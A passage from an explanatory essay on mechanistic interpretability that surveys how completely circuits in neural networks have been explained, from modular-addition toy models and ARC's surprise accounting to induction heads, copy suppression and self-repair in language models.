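Explanations may also become shorter as methods improve. Gao notes that a well-known circuit from 2022 includes over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while his team's recent circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the recent circuits come from models trained to have very few connections, so his team has not yet explained an ordinary model more briefly.

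The small circuits may also be less accurate than they look. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) reports that pruning, which strips a model down to such a circuit, can reach a low loss even on a nonsense task. It also reports that some parts play different roles in the pruned model than in the full one.

### Wentworth and Shah on reaching 99 percent

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in his comments on the 2023 dialogue that explanations be organised around small sets of variables that almost completely determine some outcome. Researchers who know those variables can ignore everything else that might have influenced the outcome. In Bushnaq's imagined drawing network, for example, the fifty numbers determine the picture, so somebody studying the later layers doesn't need to know how the earlier ones produced those numbers.

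A finding like this rules out many possible interactions even if nobody has fully explained the mechanism. It would give researchers the guarantee that the commenter on Gao's essay thought was unattainable, at least for one outcome at a time. But the variables have to determine the outcome very precisely. Wentworth thought Greenblatt's figure of 99 percent was a reasonable rule of thumb, but that some cases might need much more.

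Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that interpretability researchers were already looking for small sets of components, but couldn't find a sparse explanation that recovered 99 percent of the loss, even for one piece of behaviour. Wentworth answered that they should keep analysing the remainder until they reached that level, as scientists do in other fields. Shah said that people had tried this and that it wasn't enough. With existing methods, a circuit that recovers 99 percent has to include a large fraction of the model.

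The two disagreed about the cause. Shah accepted that the methods might be bad, but guessed that the networks themselves are messy, in which case better methods will not make the circuits small. Wentworth expected that better methods would, because he thought current ones were "pretty primitive". Shah remained optimistic about interpretability, since he wasn't convinced that it needs to reach 99 percent to be useful.

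The question is difficult partly because "sparse" can mean two things. Bushnaq objected in the same thread that a sparse autoencoder has few active entries on any one input but more entries in total than the layer has dimensions, so it doesn't provide the small summary Wentworth wanted. Nanda thought it was enough for only a few variables to matter on each input. A circuit that used a different 1 percent of the network on each prompt could meet Nanda's standard but not Bushnaq's.

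Interpretability research at Anthropic suggests one way Wentworth could turn out to be right. The company's Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, a suspected by-product of superposition. These weights connect components that never interact on real text, and they are useless or even harmful to the model. If researchers could identify and remove them, they might find a much sparser network underneath, though for large models this is still a hope.

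Experiments could help settle Wentworth and Shah's disagreement. Researchers could build a network whose true circuit is small and known, then measure how much of the network current methods must include to recover 99 percent of the loss. If the methods must include most of this network too, they are at fault. If they find the small circuit here but must include 60 percent of the components in an ordinary language model of similar size, Shah's view becomes more likely.

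Wentworth would be proved right if somebody even once recovered 99 percent of the loss in the ordinary model with, say, 2 percent of its components, on the same prompts and with the same type of ablation. Shah's view can't be confirmed as decisively, because failing to find a smaller circuit doesn't prove that none exists.

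## Small networks explained almost completely

Wentworth and Shah could not settle whether networks are messy or current methods are poor, partly because nobody knows what a complete explanation of a language model would look like. Explanations of small networks trained on mathematical puzzles are easier to judge, because people already know how to solve the puzzles and, for most puzzles, researchers can run the network on every possible input. Several groups have also studied the same few puzzles in succession, so we can see what each new explanation changed.

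### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. After training on 30 percent of the possible pairs, it added nearly all the others correctly.

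According to their explanation, the network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. On the 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 lies at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

*cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b*

*sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b*

The cosine and sine of 210 degrees are −0.87 and −0.5, and those of 240 degrees are −0.5 and −0.87. The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0, and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 on the clock.

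The network then gives each candidate answer *c* the score cos(a + b − c), which is highest when *c* is correct. Here 3 scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 are close behind at 0.87. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees, widens the gap: 3 still scores 1, while 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five such circles.

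A formula with only these five waves explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005. The formula therefore recovered slightly more than 100 percent of the loss, and the 5 percent of variance it left out had slightly worsened the network's performance.

The explanation also supported a conclusion that the network's outputs could not. This network shows grokking: it gets the training examples right early, then much later suddenly starts to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five waves through training and found that the circular mechanism had grown gradually for thousands of steps before accuracy on new examples jumped, which happened as the network lost the answers it had memorised. This changed what the explanation was used for, but the change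 came from having an explanation at all, not from extending one.

### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. In some networks, they fixed the attention weights so that both inputs always counted equally. The method described above, which they call the Clock algorithm, has to multiply the two inputs. Attention makes that easy, but the networks with fixed attention weights learned a different method.

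These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint between them. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies at 225 degrees. Doubling this gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3. Their midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, at 45 degrees, and doubling that gives 90 degrees too. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line is nearest. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, which is why this is called the Pizza algorithm.

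The method breaks down for numbers opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are 6 and 8. The formula for the score reflects this:

*score of c = |cos((a − b) / 2)| × cos(a + b − c)*

The first factor in the Pizza formula shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Under the Clock algorithm, the correct answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the inputs are, so the two accounts make different predictions. Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on a fixed-attention network reduced to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent. A network with ordinary attention behaved as the Clock account predicts.

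The original account therefore did not need revising for the kind of network it described, but the natural guess that every small transformer would learn this task in the same way was wrong. Zhong and colleagues changed the network, not the share of it they explained, so their result is only indirect evidence about what explaining more of one network would reveal. It does show that someone could easily miss a new mechanism, because both kinds of network add correctly and both use circles.

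Networks trained on the same task may also use other mechanisms. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the team left for later study. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in an image-generating network called a diffusion model, which was trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

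### How an explanation becomes a proof

Neither account explained how the MLP computed its output. Nanda and colleagues described its inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues ran it on every possible input to confirm that it doubled the angle. Both can be done without understanding the MLP. No loss-based score could have revealed this gap, since the first account already scored over 100 percent.

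A stricter test is to use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and use an explanation of them to compute a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A record of the program's steps serves as the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply the method to explanations however they were found.

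Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy require no explanation of how the network works. One consists of running the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof very long. The other is the trivial proof that the accuracy is at least 0 percent, which is short but useless. An explanation is valuable if it allows a fairly short proof of a good lower bound.

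Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) describe one way to do this in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates the idealised network's lead, which is the correct answer's score minus the runner-up's. It then calculates the most that differences between the real and idealised networks' scores could reduce this lead. If the lead is 3 and the differences could reduce it by at most 2, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 4, the program cannot count that input as correct, even if the real network gets it right. The method saves computation by calculating the leads and possible reductions for many inputs at once.

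The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, supported the compact proofs project. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses the resulting trade-off between a proof's length and the strength of its guarantee. In Gross and colleagues' results, shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees, but a proof that used more of the network's structure could give a better guarantee for the same length.

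The main obstacle was error with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1 from the correct answer's lead. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 1. A proof has to allow for all 100 subtracting, which would reduce the lead by 10. If the lead is 3, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof fails. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation lacks a mechanism, or only that many harmless errors add up in the worst case. Gross and colleagues found that such errors compound, and reported that their proofs had not led to any "qualitatively novel insights".

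### What the neurons do

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this test on the MLP in Pizza networks. Each neuron there adds up its inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. It was unclear how neurons this simple could double an angle.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a characteristic offset, *φ*. If *θ* is the angle of the midpoint, and one ignores the midpoint's distance from the centre, then

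*activity = cos(θ + φ), or 0 if that is negative*

*weight on answer c = cos(c + 2φ)*

The doubling comes from the 2 in the second line. Suppose there are eight neurons, with offsets every 45 degrees from 0 to 315. For the sum 7 + 8, the midpoint is at 225 degrees and only three neurons are active. The table shows how they score three candidate answers on the 12-hour clock.

| Offset | Activity | Weight on 3 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 6 |
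|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 135° | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 180° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| **Total score** | | **1** | **0.87** | **0** |

Each total is the sum of activity times weight and equals cos(a + b − c). For 1 + 2, whose midpoint lies on the opposite side, a different set of three neurons is active, and they also give 3 the highest score.

With eight neurons, the scores are a little off for midpoints that fall between the offsets. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral, the area under a curve, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle:

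*∫ max(0, cos(θ + φ)) × cos(c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(2θ − c)*

Since 2*θ* is the same angle as *a* + *b*, this is the score the network needs. In the main 512-neuron network that Yip and colleagues studied, the real sums were within 3 to 5 percent of the integral. They could prove only that the error was at most 48 to 70 percent, depending on the circle. They think the bound is this loose because they don't fully understand how gaps between some rectangles make up for overlaps between others. They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron wrote to the same circle it read from, as the explanation requires.

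This counts as new content, since nobody had listed numerical integration among the things an MLP might do. The form changed too. The earlier, partial description of the MLP was in effect a table of 3,481 input pairs, and the fuller explanation replaced it with a single, shorter formula. A table that size is still manageable, but it grows with the square of the range of numbers, while the formula stays the same.

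Yip and colleagues also noticed something odd. Although theirs was a Pizza network, the Clock formula described its final scores better, explaining 98 percent of the variance against 86 percent. The reason was a weaker signal in each neuron, on a circle with twice the step size, which contributes a term proportional to

*−cos(a − b) × cos(a + b − c)*

When the inputs are on opposite sides, cos(a − b) is −1, so this term raises the correct answer's score just where the Pizza method fails. When the inputs are close together, it lowers that score. The combined scores therefore depend much less on the distance between the inputs and look like those of a Clock network.

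Zhong and colleagues had found a term of the same form but concluded that it did not play a significant role, because on its own it got only 16.7 percent of sums right. In Yip and colleagues' network, it accounts for much of the pattern in the scores. This modest revision came from studying what the Pizza account left unexplained. The work covers only networks with fixed attention, so it doesn't explain the MLP in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

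### Combining shuffles

A harder task uses the 120 possible shuffles of five cards, including the one that leaves every card in place. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network has to identify that shuffle from the two it is given. The shuffles form a mathematical group. The numbers on a clock form another, so modular addition is a simpler version of the same task.

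Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing the two shuffles in turn. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adds up the diagonal of the result. For the most important set of matrices in their network, that sum is the number of cards that end up where they started, minus one. Undoing the correct candidate returns all five cards to their places, so it scores 4. Undoing a wrong one returns at most three, so it scores 2 or less.

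Two sets of matrices explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and keeping only those sets reduced the loss by 70 percent. Rotations can also be written as matrices, and for rotations the method reduces to the trigonometry described above. The account of modular addition is therefore still correct, as one case of a more general rule.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined the same task and described what looked like a different algorithm, in which neurons rule out answers. Suppose one neuron tracks whether the third card ends up on top. It receives one number that depends on where the first shuffle puts that card, and another that depends on which position the second shuffle moves to the top. If the two positions match, the card ends up on top, the numbers cancel and the neuron is inactive. When the neuron is active,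 it favours answers in which the third card does not end up on top. The account is named after cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that all move a given card to the same position.

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. For example, the coset account does not specify which numbers a neuron uses to represent the five positions. If they were 1.00, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.04, positions that did not match would also nearly cancel, and the network would often be wrong.

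According to Wu and colleagues, the numbers come from five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each position. Each neuron compares two of these points along a direction shared by all neurons in its circuit, and a complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. The scores then depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, whichever two shuffles the network received. Running the idealised network once is therefore enough to determine its output for all 14,400 possible inputs.

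The researchers trained 100 networks and tried to prove how accurate each one was. For 45 of them, the new account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent, and the program took about a third as long as checking every input. The coset account never guaranteed more than 0 percent.

The new account also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues found that in many of these, the neurons did not share a direction or some of the 25 pairs were missing. Yet all 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had observed, so someone who checked only those properties would have believed that one explanation covered them all.

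Wu and colleagues caution that a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because their way of turning the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. That caution applies to the coset account, but the earlier evidence for that account was also weak. It came partly from interventions, and when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, the results still favored the coset account.

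This is the clearest revision in these studies. The observations about single neurons still hold, but in the new account the network compares pairs of positions, where Chughtai and colleagues had assumed a general matrix multiplication. The new account also explains a puzzle from the earlier work, why networks learn one set of matrices much more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common set and 100 for the rare one.

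### Counting surprises

ARC thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, since they require proving that very many small effects don't combine into a large one. It prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For the networks that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

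A heuristic explanation needs a different kind of score, because it proves nothing. ARC's surprise accounting adds up two quantities, both in bits:

*total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation*

One bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land as predicted. The first term counts how many things in the explanation happened to work out, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour remains to someone who accepts the explanation.

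ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with some NOT gates between them. It has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
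| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so noticing the OR gate makes each of the 256 results less surprising. The other two patterns together mean that the lower half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the upper half. One half must therefore be TRUE, so the OR at the end always gives TRUE.

The pattern of NOT gates reduced the total by less than a tenth of a bit, and the last pattern reduced it by 84 bits. The last pattern also changed how the explanation could be used, because one could now say that the circuit would always give TRUE, rather than only that it usually would. But ARC built the circuit to have this structure, so the example shows that completing an explanation can matter this much, but doesn't show that it does in networks that people train.

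### Ten parameters, then 32, then 432

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on the networks that read a list of numbers one at a time, then report the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these that ARC discusses has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 tries. Its preference for one position over the other depends on a weighted difference between the two numbers, and the weights change depending on which of six regions the inputs fall in. ARC's explanation checks that the weights are suitable in every region, and counts the surprise of each check:

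- The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size, contribute 14 bits.
- In 4 regions, it matters only which of the two weights is larger, which contributes 4 bits.
- In the other 2 regions, the weights have to be almost equal. They agree to within 1 part in 2,048, a coincidence worth 11 bits in each region, or 22 in total.

These add up to 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains, because the checks also predict the error rate. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection training applied to produce it. ARC judges it plausible that 40 bits meets this standard, since training probably had to make those weights nearly equal, but nobody measured how much selection took place.

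The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. It already has too many regions for ARC to accept a plain list of them as an explanation. The researchers used approximate symmetries in the network to treat similar cases together, which let them estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs. They believe they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, though they are less sure than for the smaller one.

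The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes lists of ten numbers, and is 95.3 percent accurate. Checking regions was infeasible, so ARC looked for features. One neuron approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or 0 if it doesn't. For a list that begins 3, 9, 5, these neurons would hold 3 and 6 after the second number, and 9 and 0 after the third. Three more neurons combine these values to find the largest number when one recent position is left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest number.

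ARC got no further than these 5 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections and fit no simple description. The researchers built a network by hand that uses the same idea and is 99 percent accurate, but it has 22 neurons. They could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. They had also ignored small approximation errors, which became more serious for the more complicated neurons.

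To explain this network completely, ARC expects to need both features and the earlier method of checking cases after exploiting symmetries, with most of the work done by algorithm. If this forecast is right, the complete explanation will have a different form from the partial one. The differences between the explanations of the three networks are weaker evidence that explaining more changes the kind of explanation, because the networks differ in size and a larger network may simply need another method.

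ARC has challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its structure, as precisely as random testing could with the same amount of computation. Commenters on the announcement soon made some progress. One found that four neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described the activations as moving along a spiral as the network reads the list, with the position on the spiral indicating where a number occurred. That commenter then worked out a separate linear calculation for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions of the two largest numbers. ARC had predicted roughly this mixture of geometry and a list of cases, but no one in the exchange claimed to have met the challenge.

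### Puzzles with short answers

The network that Nanda and colleagues explained has over 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the one ARC has so far failed to explain. This is partly because ARC sets a stricter standard. But mathematicians had also long known an elegant solution to modular addition, the larger network's task, so researchers could recognise the circles in it.

We can state the correct answer to every puzzle here in a sentence, and for finding the second-largest number, ARC could even choose weights by hand that outperform the trained ones. There is no known rule of this kind for predicting the next word of a newspaper article, which may depend on thousands of facts, such as who won an election or where a company has its offices, that do not follow from anything simpler. Under ARC's accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network's memorised facts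 if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. A full account of a language model might therefore contain some mechanisms as neat as the circle and a great many facts that can only be listed, and we cannot infer the proportions from puzzles with exact solutions.

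## Circuits in language models under stricter tests

Researchers have no known solution to check a language model against, but they can propose a mechanism and later test it more strictly. They have done this with several well-known explanations, so their beliefs before and after the stricter tests can be compared.

### What induction heads match

Causal scrubbing, the test Greenblatt wanted for tasks with known algorithms, comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever a hypothesis implies that doing so won't hurt performance. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

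*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the test to a small language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The researchers looked only at predictions made right after tokens where induction tends to help. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text. The test therefore measures how much of this 0.053 difference a hypothesis about the heads recovers.

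The simple account of induction consists of three claims about the head at the second "Tessa". Its query depends only on the token "Tessa". The key it matches at "Quill" depends only on an earlier head, which recorded that "Tessa" came just before. The value it copies depends only on the token "Quill". The researchers tested each claim alone and then all three together. They tested four broader versions of the account the same way.

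| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the simple account allows | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also three first-layer heads, treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
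| Also the full output of several first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

Much of the gain came from the first layer, where heads often attend to the current token and alter its representation in a predictable way. The induction heads have probably adapted to the altered version. Another part of the gain seems to have come from matching more than one token. For example, if a text has mentioned "Aunt Tessa Quill" and "Cousin Tessa Brook" and now reaches "Aunt Tessa", a head that also compares the preceding word will favour "Quill".

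All of this is still matching and copying, so the content of the explanation did not change. The explanation did need a modest revision, because an intervention refuted the claim that the query depends only on the current token. The researchers themselves called the simple hypothesis "quite incorrect".

The explanation with the highest score in the table, 91 percent, isn't the best one, because the researchers reached that score by leaving several heads untouched instead of stating what those heads do. They then looked for a more specific hypothesis, which scored 86 percent.

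In their dialogue, Greenblatt and colleagues estimated that strict induction would recover only 10 to 20 percent of the loss, and one of them thought this fitted Redwood's results. The published figure of 35 percent may not conflict with that estimate, because they were imagining replacing the heads with a short program, whereas the scrubbed hypothesis only limits which information the heads receive and still uses the network's own weights to process it.

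### Backup heads and opposing heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Ana and Tom went to the beach, Tom gave a towel to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Ana". On their account, some attention heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to a group called name movers, which attend to "Ana" instead of "Tom" and copy that name to the output.

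They measured performance by comparing the two names' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3 percent of the time.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The gap between the logits fell by only 5 percent, far less than they expected, because other heads had taken over the copying. The team added eight of these to the circuit as backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals before the knockout. They had also found two heads that attend to the right name and then lower its score. They guessed that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

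The final circuit has 26 heads, and it kept 87 percent of the gap when everything else was replaced by its average. A smaller circuit without the backup and opposing heads came closer to the model, with a gap within about 0.1 of the model's, compared with a difference of 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. A researcher who looked only at that score would have had no reason to include the extra heads.

A test of completeness gave the reason to include them. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough to get the answer. An explanation that mentions only one of them reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly. But if that circuit is removed from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still works using the other circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the model, and checked whether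 the two still behaved alike.

When the researchers removed heads at random, or a whole group at a time, the 26-head circuit passed and the smaller one did not. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original gap. These sets mixed heads from different groups and usually had no clear interpretation, so the explanation was still incomplete.

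The search for missing parts mostly added to the explanation, and the main steps were still detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other one. Many of the backup heads do something the team had already described, but usually only after other heads are knocked out. The opposing heads are a better candidate for new content, because the three steps give no reason to expect them.

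Wang and colleagues also found that induction heads in this circuit have a function that the usual description of such heads doesn't cover. Their output indicates where the repeated name first occurred, and other heads use this information to steer attention away from that position.

The circuit leaves out all the MLPs. Knocking out any single one after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them made the task impossible. Wang and colleagues also explain why the model prefers "Ana" to "Tom", but not why it expects a name at all or when it prefers another word. Their choice of measure hid this gap. They found that GPT-2 Small gave the right name an average probability of just 49 percent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets the task right only 79.7 percent of the time.

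### One opposing head on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later examined what one of the two opposing heads does on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has just appeared. The head detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. Nanda used this head as his best example in the dialogue.

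They began with the weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten that the head suppresses most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could attend only to the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and could only lower the score of whichever token it attended to. To measure what remained, they used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

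*effect explained = 1 − (average divergence with only copy suppression) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect averaged out)*

This gave 76.9 percent, the source of the 77 percent that Nanda described as a share of the loss. The figure for the net effect on the loss was 82 percent. It fell to 45 percent when McDougall and colleagues counted the size of every change in loss, so that increases and decreases could not cancel. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so much of its effect can cancel out in the net figure. The same procedure recovered over 50 percent of the effect of many other heads, though none scored as high as this one.

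The stricter test concerns what determines where the head attends. If copy suppression fully explains the head, its attention to "love" should depend only on how strongly the model predicts "love". When McDougall and colleagues kept only that part of the query, they recovered 25 percent. They raised this to 61 percent by including related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting two correction numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Nanda's figure of 30 to 40 percent, given in conversation, lies between the two.

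Those corrections contain about 100,000 numbers, around half as many as the head has parameters, so the improvement from 25 to 61 percent came partly from a much longer explanation. The related words fit the same kind of explanation, since suppressing "prison" after "prisons" is a loose form of suppressing a repeat. But nobody has identified the rest of the information in the query. McDougall and colleagues think it unlikely that the head has a fundamentally different reason for attending where it does, because the unexplained part of the query tends to matter in the same cases as the explained part.

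This mostly added to the account of the indirect-object task. The head lowers the right name's score, as Wang and colleagues said. The newer study explains that it does so because the name movers have predicted a name that already appeared in the text. Only the label needed revising, because the head suppresses many things besides names. The head also scored highest in GPT-2 Small on a test for "anti-induction", in which a head lowers the score of the token that induction would predict. Researchers had described one general mechanism as two special ones because they had studied it on two narrow tasks.

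### How self-repair distorts the remainder

The backup heads are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text by comparing two numbers. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the right token's logit without help from any later component. If nothing compensated and no later component used the head's output, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly that amount. The difference is the self-repair:

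*self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect*

In their example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Part of this self-repair requires no backup component. Before the model computes its logits, a rescaling step divides the residual stream by roughly its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every other contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2 percent. Rescaling adds 0.3 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, almost the same as in Rushing and Nanda's example. They estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 percent of self-repair.

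Copy suppression accounts for some of the rest. If a researcher disables the heads that copy a name, the opposing heads have nothing to suppress, and the right name recovers some of its score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to this. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output, and these neurons vary by prompt.

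Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the token better without the head. A fixed correction therefore cannot remove the effect of self-repair from a measurement.

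Self-repair can change any score that compares an explanation with an ablation. Suppose that without self-repair, ablating a head would raise the loss by 0.05 nats and replacing it with an explanation would raise it by 0.01. The explanation would score 80 percent. If later components repair 0.03 of the damage from the ablation but none of the explanation's smaller error, the score falls to 50 percent. If they also repair the explanation's error completely, it rises to 100 percent. The explanation is equally accurate in all three cases, but the share that appears unexplained ranges from zero to 50 percent. McDougall and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring only the head's direct effect on the output, which leaves out its effects through later components.

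Later layers may counteract earlier ones even when no part of the model has been disabled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the layer just before it had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Layers further apart showed no such pattern.

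Training seems to produce this behaviour. In one model, it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, a researcher might correctly explain a feature in one layer's output without knowing that the next layer removes it.

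GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. Researchers identified name movers and copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, so their account of how components interact may be missing something common in newer models. They would not have found it by explaining more of GPT-2, since it would be a difference between models.

### Two explanations of addition

Language models can often add small numbers correctly without writing out any steps. Two studies of how they do it reached conclusions that look incompatible.

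Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on all four basic operations. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each has a small effect, and 158 gets the highest score because many neurons raise it.

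Their circuit of attention heads and MLPs kept 96 percent of the model's performance and needed only about 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers. They sorted 91 percent of these neurons into types of heuristic. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 points on prompts that fitted that type, and by less on other prompts. Where the model still answered correctly, other heuristics presumably supplied the answer.

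In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models adding numbers from 0 to 99 and found a method much closer to the Clock algorithm from modular addition. The models represent each number by its position on a straight line and on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, a combination they call a helix. On the circle of 10, for example, 27 is at 7 and 35 is at 5. Adding them by rotation gives 2, the last digit of 62, and the same addition on the circle of 100 gives 62.

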